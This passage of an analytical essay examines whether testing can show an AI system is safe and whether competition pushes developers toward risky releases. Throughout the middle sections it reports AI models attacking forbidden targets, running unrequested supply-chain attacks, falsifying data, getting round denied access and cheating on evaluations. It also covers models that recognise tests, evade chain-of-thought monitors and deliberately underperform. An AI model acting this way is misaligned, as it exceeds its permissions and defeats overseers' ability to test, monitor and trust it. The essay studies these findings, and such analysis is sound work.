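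A developer might point to its record instead. If a company has built five safe models by the same method, and nobody knows anything else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the sixth will be safe too. Littlewood and Strigini thought such estimates were probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. AI models may not fit that assumption well, since developers try to make each one considerably more capable than the last.

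Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find the common faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to show up. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence of safety. The companies in Karnofsky's story, which patch each kind of misbehaviour they notice, would have both problems.

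AI developers can often run many tests at once and much faster than real time, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli allowed for faster testing. If a system receives only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard. The grid company could fit its 200 years into about a week by running 10,000 simulations in parallel. Finding rare faults therefore depends partly on money. But someone still has to judge whether the agent did the right thing in each run, and the simulator has to resemble the real grid.

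### Conditions that the tests leave out

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If long heatwaves make up 1% of the agent's working time and the simulator never includes one, the agent could fail in every heatwave, for an overall failure rate of 1%. This is ten times the upper bound that the company calculated from 3,000 clean runs, and even 3 million clean runs in the same simulator would not reveal the fault.

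Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot test software in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. Engineers can often avoid this problem with physical products by testing them under more stress than they will meet in use, since a bridge that holds a heavy lorry will also hold a light one. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so it can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Some software has still been very reliable, such as that in the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. But people learned how reliable such products were by operating many copies of them.

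The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem in AI as an "evaluation gap". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set extremely hard hacking problems and included an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

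The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also gave Astra difficult hacking challenges before its release. In AISI's simulations, somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The software was outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra therefore looked more dangerous than Sol in AISI's test, although it had looked much safer in OpenAI's. The two tests were fairly similar, since both used hard hacking problems and ran without the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

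The wording of the instructions also affected the rate. The system card gives a lower figure for AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500. A developer that had tried only the second wording might have dismissed the behaviour as a curiosity. It is safest to treat 29.2% as the rate under one set of conditions, not as a general property of the model.

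OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools. A judge model then compared each replay with the real record and had to pick the real one. It chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, so the replays were fairly convincing. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate is equivalent to about 630 cases per million similar tasks.

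Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound for such actions is about 55 per million tasks. This result is useful for coding work inside OpenAI, but the company considers it a less direct guide to how the models will behave with outside users, whose tasks are different.

### Systems that recognise a test

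Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed someone was testing them.

More recent figures are higher. When Apollo tested Astra, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models do, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. Models can also work out details about who is testing them. AISI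 reports that an agent running in a closed-off part of the institute's research platform identified AISI by name, despite some countermeasures, and inferred one human operator's identity.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the instructions included an explanation of the harm that false data would do. For those conditions, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. But Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often detected that it was in a test.

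How much to discount a clean test record depends on what a dangerous system does when it is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use. If it recognises half of 3,000 test runs, the other 1,500 still count as evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises them all, no number of clean runs provides evidence about its behaviour in real use. A more cautious system might misbehave only when it was sure that nobody was testing it. It would behave well even in tests it failed to recognise, so a low rate of evaluation awareness would not be reassuring.

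A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a set of eight experiments on 37 openly available models, found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being open to control can diverge substantially. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks offer some reassurance. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had done so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. If Astra had behaved better only when it noticed a test, its advantage should have shrunk. However, this check can exclude only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion.

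Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think that its actions have no real consequences. According to OpenAI's account of the AISI tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation. AISI could not yet say how much this had influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that wrongly believes its targets are fake could do real harm. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

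### Misreading the results

Testers also have to interpret what a model did, and this has become harder. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A developer could not tell from that range whether Sol could carry out a month-long project unsupervised.

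In April 2026, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, described models whose work looks better than it is. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Both reports fit Karnofsky's point that trainers can penalise only what they detect. Rewarding work that convinces trainers can teach a model to produce convincing work whether or not it is good, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

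On the other hand, people found the cheating by examining the records. To do this, many testers rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating and better at controlling what it wrote. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without a specialised monitor detecting it.

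OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade detection. They are evidence of what Astra can do, but only weak evidence of what it tends to do. The system card does also mention some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew the monitor was there. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. In one series of sabotage tests, a monitor with access to the full record, which OpenAI had tuned to miss as little as possible, caught almost everything. The monitoring OpenAI uses in practice must also avoid constant false alarms, and it sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent.

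Less readable reasoning also affects the replayed coding tasks, because OpenAI's monitor detected misbehaviour there from the chain of thought. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 76, and most of Astra's apparent improvement would disappear. There is no evidence that detection fell this far, and Astra also did better on some tests that did not depend on reading its reasoning. But both the comparison and the bound of 55 in a million need a separate estimate of how much the monitor misses. The bound would double if the monitor missed half of the worst cases.

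### What tests have caught

Despite these problems, tests do find dangerous behaviour. AISI discovered Astra's unrequested attacks before the public could use the model. Astra frequently suspected a simulation and attacked anyway, so it is very unlikely to be a system that always recognises tests and tries to look safe in them. It also asked for permission in most of the runs, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. This looks more like overeagerness to finish the task than a concealed plan. AISI sees its purpose as finding such behaviour in controlled evaluations before more capable models are in wide use. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its internal tests raised enough doubt about the model.

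Developers can also use tests to guide repairs. OpenAI placed its models Sol and Astra in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and opportunities to do damage. Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of these tasks, and Astra did so in 3.4%. In another test, the models met a barrier such as denied access, and Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the second test after it had finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained Astra to pass it.

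In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, had reduced all ten of the failures they targeted. If this result holds up, developers may be able to repair known faults much faster than people could alone. This partly answers the employee in Karnofsky's story who complains that every way of showing the risk is low is slow and expensive. But a failure can still happen after it has been reduced, and researchers can only target failures that someone has already found.

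The failures that developers already know about may not be the important ones. AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that other models had already carried out, and OpenAI designed its forbidden-target test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security, AISI concluded that information from past incidents is valuable, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question."

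A December 2026 result illustrates both the value and the limits of testing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

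These models had no safeguards, and they faced automated protection but no human defenders. The network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, the test revealed a dangerous ability sooner than the experts who built the test had expected. AISI also stressed that its results are a minimum estimate of what the models can do. A model that fails a test may succeed with more time, better tools or a person helping it.

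### Safety cases

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, sets out step by step why an AI system is safe in the specific setting where its developer trains or deploys it. The developer has to state exactly what it claims, divide the claim into smaller ones, and give evidence for each. A regulator or customer can then look for the weakest step.

The grid company might argue that its agent cannot cause a widespread blackout. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024, using offensive hacking as its example. Inability arguments are probably the easiest to support with tests, but Zero Energy suggests they may not hold for long. Once an agent can do serious damage, the company has to argue either that the agent would not do it or that something else would stop it.

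Arguing that the agent would not do damage runs into all the difficulties with evaluation awareness, since it depends on how the agent behaves when nobody is testing it. Arguing that something would stop it is often easier. The utilities could fit a simple mechanical limit on how much power the agent can reroute in an hour, and engineers could verify that limit without knowing anything about the agent's goals. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs and small changes to trusted designs for much the same reason. However, the utilities wanted an agent that could manage the whole network in an emergency, and a strict limit would make it less able to do that.

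Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, such as long failure-free trials, a good record with similar systems and independent monitoring. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about conventional software, agreed that two kinds of evidence justify more confidence than one, but calculated that the improvement would not be dramatic. They also complained that people usually combined the evidence informally and unconvincingly. A safety case at least makes explicit how the evidence is combined. If regulators required one before release, a company that found no problems with its agent would also have to explain why its tests would have detected any that existed.

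### Proving safety and detecting danger

Nobody can prove that an AI system is safe, but that is true of almost everything, and it does not mean that nobody can detect a dangerous system. No drug trial rules out every rare side effect, and people sensibly take the drug anyway if the remaining risk is small. If the lack of proof were the only problem with AI testing, developers would sometimes be unlucky, but they would not be especially prone to releasing dangerous systems by mistake.

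The accident argument depends on the second claim being true of at least some systems. The important number is the share of dangerous systems that pass the tests. In the earlier example, where one agent in ten is dangerous, the company's tests would have to catch about 97% of the dangerous ones for releasing an agent that passes to be worthwhile for society as a whole, and even then they would not prove whether any particular agent is safe.

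The evidence that tests can catch unsafe behavior is much stronger than the evidence that they can establish safety. Testers have repeatedly caught present-day models misbehaving, including models that had identified the situation as a possible test. But a dangerous system that passes looks just like a safe one until something goes wrong, so successful detections don't reveal how many dangerous systems were missed. Another concern is that several of the best current tests were developed because a model had done something harmful that earlier tests had not led anyone to expect. None of those failures was close to catastrophic, and it remains uncertain whether a system capable of catastrophe would be as easy to detect as Astra was.

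A large blind audit would help settle the question. One team would prepare a set of capable models, some with hidden dangerous tendencies, and independent auditors would try to identify those without knowing how many there were. In December 2025, AISI published a smaller exercise of this kind, an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. Under the 3/*n* rule, auditors would have to catch every one of nearly 90 dangerous models to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 3.4% of such models, the standard in the grid example.

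Sceptics of the accident argument could fairly cite such a result if the hidden tendencies resembled those that arise in ordinary training and the models were good at recognising tests. To check this, developers could publish, before each release, what they expect the model never to do, and then compare that prediction with how the model behaves in use. A serious failure that good tests had seemed to rule out would show that at least one dangerous system can pass them.

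The argument would hold even if the auditors did fairly well. If they missed ten of the 90 dangerous agents, an agent that passed would have about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. That is roughly three times the risk society would accept, but well below the 4% that the grid company would accept even without a rival.

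## Whether competition makes careful developers take more risk

The grid company accepts a risk of up to 4% when it has no rival and up to 8% when one is close behind. Those limits follow from invented payoffs, so they illustrate how competition could change a careful developer's decision but aren't evidence that it usually does. Researchers have studied the question with mathematical models, experiments on paid volunteers and surveys of experts. Some of the danger comes from having several developers, even if none of them minds being beaten.

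### Several developers without a race

Suppose five companies have each built the same kind of agent, and each wants to release it only if that would be good for the world, but releasing it would actually do more harm than good. Each company makes its own estimate of the benefit, and some of the estimates will be too high. A single company with a high enough estimate can release the agent, so the most optimistic of the five decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

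In the model, a developer's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the agent whenever the developer's error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five developers hold back is 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. With ten developers, that chance is 82%.

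Nobody in this example is greedy or in a hurry, and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

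The 58% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. AI companies build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five releases the agent falls to about 41%. If the errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer. But then all five are wrong whenever one is, so none of them can warn about the danger.

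Developers can reduce the problem by asking why nobody else has released the agent. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before a developer acts on it, assuming that the true values of possible releases also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is zero for a single developer, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If four developers adopted that threshold, the chance that at least one would release an agent with a true value of −1 would fall from about 50% to 9%, though they would also hold back some good agents.

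*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, therefore objects to the idea that the curse affects agents however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it without talking to each other, but doubt that people can do the necessary calculations. A majority vote is simpler. It would go wrong only if at least three of the five developers were wrong at once, which has a probability of about 3%. A group can also decide by consensus, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines.

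Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A developer who always deferred would sometimes hold back a system that was both safe and useful.

Competition makes these remedies harder to use. If four other companies have finished the same agent and are holding it back, the fifth has good reason to recheck its own estimate. But in a race, the others may not have finished, so the fifth learns little from the fact that they haven't released one. A company that sets a higher threshold may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

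### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between developers who mind being beaten. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

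A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most about *s* − Δ to the second team. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the second team values at *s*(1 − *e*). It will try to overtake if

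*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to win. With a lead of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

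An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. Few people would think so if the disaster could kill everyone. Well-meaning developers should therefore have a much lower enmity, and in the model they can then be more careful. But a team can mind losing even if it doesn't hate its rival. For example, a democratic government might expect a dictatorship to use a successful AI to oppress people. Even mild enmity is dangerous when the race is close. If enmity is 0.3 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.33 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

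### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does. For an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
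|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more can be dangerous because strong teams learn when a race is close. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team feels fairly secure and chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

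If the capabilities are 1.6 and 0.4, publishing them would reduce the risk. The leader would see that it was far ahead and could choose full safety, whereas a leader who knew only its own strength would still run a 20% risk. Across all possible pairs in this example, however, publication adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones, so the average risk is higher when capabilities are public.

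This result has exceptions. If µ and the enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 67% when everyone's capability is public and 78% when teams know only their own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know no capabilities, not even their own. Extra teams do not always add danger either. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

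### Honest mistakes and the cost of safety

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their systems are. A leading team with a safety level of 0.3 knows it is accepting a 70% chance of disaster, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. The model alone therefore supports only part of Carlsmith's argument.

Competition can also make honest mistakes more common. Suppose the grid company's agent really has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company's estimates of this risk vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The company would never knowingly release an agent with a 10% risk. Without a rival, it releases the agent only if its estimate is below 4%, which happens about 2% of the time. With a rival close behind, it releases the agent if its estimate is below 8%, which happens about 25% of the time.

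In both cases, the managers sincerely believe that the risk is within their limit. Having a rival doesn't make their estimates worse, but it leads them to act on many more of the mistaken ones. With five companies making independent estimates, the chance that at least one would release such an agent would be about 11% if none were under pressure and 77% if all were. The second figure would be higher if the hurry also shortened testing and made the estimates less accurate.

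The other important assumption is that a unit of safety always slows a team down by the same amount. Suppose each unit of safety instead reduces speed by only *k* units, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. By the same reasoning, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, reducing *k* from 1 (the original model) to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If *k* is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

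Fixing faults that put customers off may set a company back very little in the race, or even help it. The model applies best to precautions customers don't notice, such as another six months of looking for hidden goals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they can expect to lose by achieving AGI. Racing can still make sense for each firm if dropping out would not stop the others.

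In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. On one side of the critical market size, the extra resources also raise the chance of disaster once AGI arrives, and on the other side they lower it. Slowing the race would therefore not always make its outcome safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could each help in some circumstances.

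The United States and China are investing faster in AGI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that people will delay an expensive decision when the outcome is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan explains the faster investment as a race in which each side acts early to stop the other from reaching AGI first.

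According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), models that Han and colleagues published between 2020 and 2022 show that regulation, rewards and differences between developers can all change how common unsafe behaviour is. The paper also cites work on international races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) and by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in which uncertainty and information affect how much countries invest in safety and whether they deploy risky technology. These models all assume that being first is valuable, but they differ on how much of the resulting danger policy could remove.

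### The assurance problem

If the grid company's rival waits, waiting is worth 0.6 to the company and releasing is worth 0.45. If the rival releases its agent, waiting is worth only 0.2. The company therefore does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same payoffs, each company would prefer that both wait, but each will release if it expects the other to.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each developer would wait if it were confident that the others would wait too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses problems of this kind. The grid company needs to be more than 62.5% sure that its rivals will wait, because at 62.5% the expected value of waiting is 0.45. If it has four rivals, all five companies decide independently, and it loses its customers as soon as any rival releases, then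 each rival must be about 89% likely to wait.

An assurance problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by releasing its agent whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither did. A company would therefore release its agent even after confirming that its rival was waiting, unless it faced a penalty. In an assurance problem, a reliable way to confirm that the rival is waiting may be enough to make the company wait too.

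An imperfect check can be enough. Suppose the grid company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly preparing a release. An inspector then checks the rival and finds nothing. If the inspector had an 80% chance of catching a cheating rival, the chance that the rival is waiting rises to 83%, so the company waits too. Even an inspector who would catch slightly more than 40% of cheating rivals would raise the company's confidence enough for it to wait.

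This also shows that the risk depends on what developers learn about each other. A race can become more dangerous when a developer learns that a rival is only a month behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and safer when it learns that the rival has stopped. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company had paused a training run without revealing how capable its models were, but rivals might suspect that it had another run elsewhere.

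The grid company faces an assurance problem only when it estimates the risk at between 4% and 8%. Below 4%, it releases the agent even if its rival waits. Above 8%, it waits even if its rival releases its own. Competition changes the decision only between those limits, so a developer that expects to lose a great deal in a disaster may hold back a system it thinks is very dangerous, however close its rivals are.

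*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common argument that someone else will build dangerous AI if we don't. It includes sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Those estimates matter because winning the race is worth very little to a developer who thinks the winner will probably be killed. Two developers with the same rivals can therefore have different incentives to race if they disagree about the danger.

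### Experiments on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, the two players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more units of the experiment's currency than Safe, whatever the other player did.

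The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or split them if the companies tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser always kept its earnings from each round.

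At the two higher levels of risk, both players could have expected to earn much more by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe, based on the average race length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

But a player could gain a lot from a little cheating. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who was always safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. Cheating once in this way is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Players could see each other's choices after each round, so an opponent could respond to cheating by choosing Unsafe in the next round.

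The final analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices from the second round on. They chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race.

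The researchers added the 10% group after the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the higher rate of Unsafe choices might partly reflect who took part. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels from the second round on were no longer statistically significant.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the main analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the same round nearly doubled the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next. Another analysis allowed each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe. In that analysis, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical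 significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if further ahead.

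Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations that gradually adopted whichever strategies earned the most. When selection was strong, always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, players did better by starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90% by starting with Safe and then copying. This fits the idea that people facing a serious risk can sustain restraint if they expect others to return it. But the simulation best matched the participants' choices when selection was very weak and the simulated players often behaved at random, so it explains only part of what people did.

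The experiment's main limitation here is that it doesn't measure the effect of competition itself. Every participant had a rival, so it can't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Participants also knew the odds of a setback, which harmed only the person who took the risk. A real developer is unsure of the risk and would impose most of the harm on others, which could make it take more risk. But it also has lawyers, regulators and months to think, which could make it more careful.

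Experiments on other kinds of contest offer more general support. In their review of this research, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risks when this can improve their ranking, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. But the size of the effect depends on the contest's rules and who is competing. These experiments seldom involve a technology whose dangers build up as people cut corners.

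Han also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven AI models in the same race and in versions with up to five players. It found no common strategy among the models, and Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating its payoffs. Changing how the same game was presented could also change the models' choices. Pham and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory. The findings give a reason not to use AI models as stand-ins for competing companies, but little evidence about how people would behave.

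### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts can see one another's ratings and reasons and then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

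On average, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at 7% if they took practical, affordable precautions. This was one of the largest reductions for any of the risks.

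"Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A very expensive computer failure could qualify while being far less severe than the disaster Carlsmith had in mind. The 7% figure is also hard to interpret because the survey didn't specify which precautions it meant, and experts may have imagined very different ones.

The experts specialized in AI risks, and some had volunteered. They rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

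The definition the experts worked from also included the claim that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts rated how much harm they expected from that process, but they weren't asked to estimate how much more often a careful developer would release a dangerous system because it had a rival. An expert could give competitive dynamics a high rating while thinking mainly of careless companies or of governments in an arms race.

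### From pressure to unsafe release

The models give good reasons to think that competition can lead careful developers to accept more risk, particularly when the race is close and precautions take time. They also show situations in which competition shouldn't have this effect, such as when the leader is far ahead or everyone already agrees that a system is too dangerous. The models don't show which of these situations AI companies are in, because nobody has measured how much a real developer minds losing or how much speed it gives up for safety.

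The experiments are consistent with the models, but they haven't isolated whether competitive pressure causes unsafe releases. A better test would have some people develop a technology alone and others develop the same technology against a rival. Both groups would see results from imperfect safety tests, and a disaster would cost other participants money too. If the second group released dangerous systems more often after seeing the same test results, that would be direct evidence for the accident argument. The experiment could also let some pairs check whether their rival was waiting to release. If those pairs released dangerous systems no more often than people working alone, this would suggest that much of the danger comes from an assurance problem that inspections could solve.

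## What AI companies did when safety was in doubt, 2025 and 2026

The decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 and 2026 are more direct evidence than games played by volunteers for £2 of what an AI company does when its own model might be dangerous. If Carlsmith is right, we would expect weak tests to sometimes mislead companies into releasing faulty systems in good faith, and more often when rivals are close. If the sceptics are right, we would expect serious doubts to be enough to stop a release. A release despite serious doubts would support the view that such releases are a form of misuse.

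### An update that passed its tests

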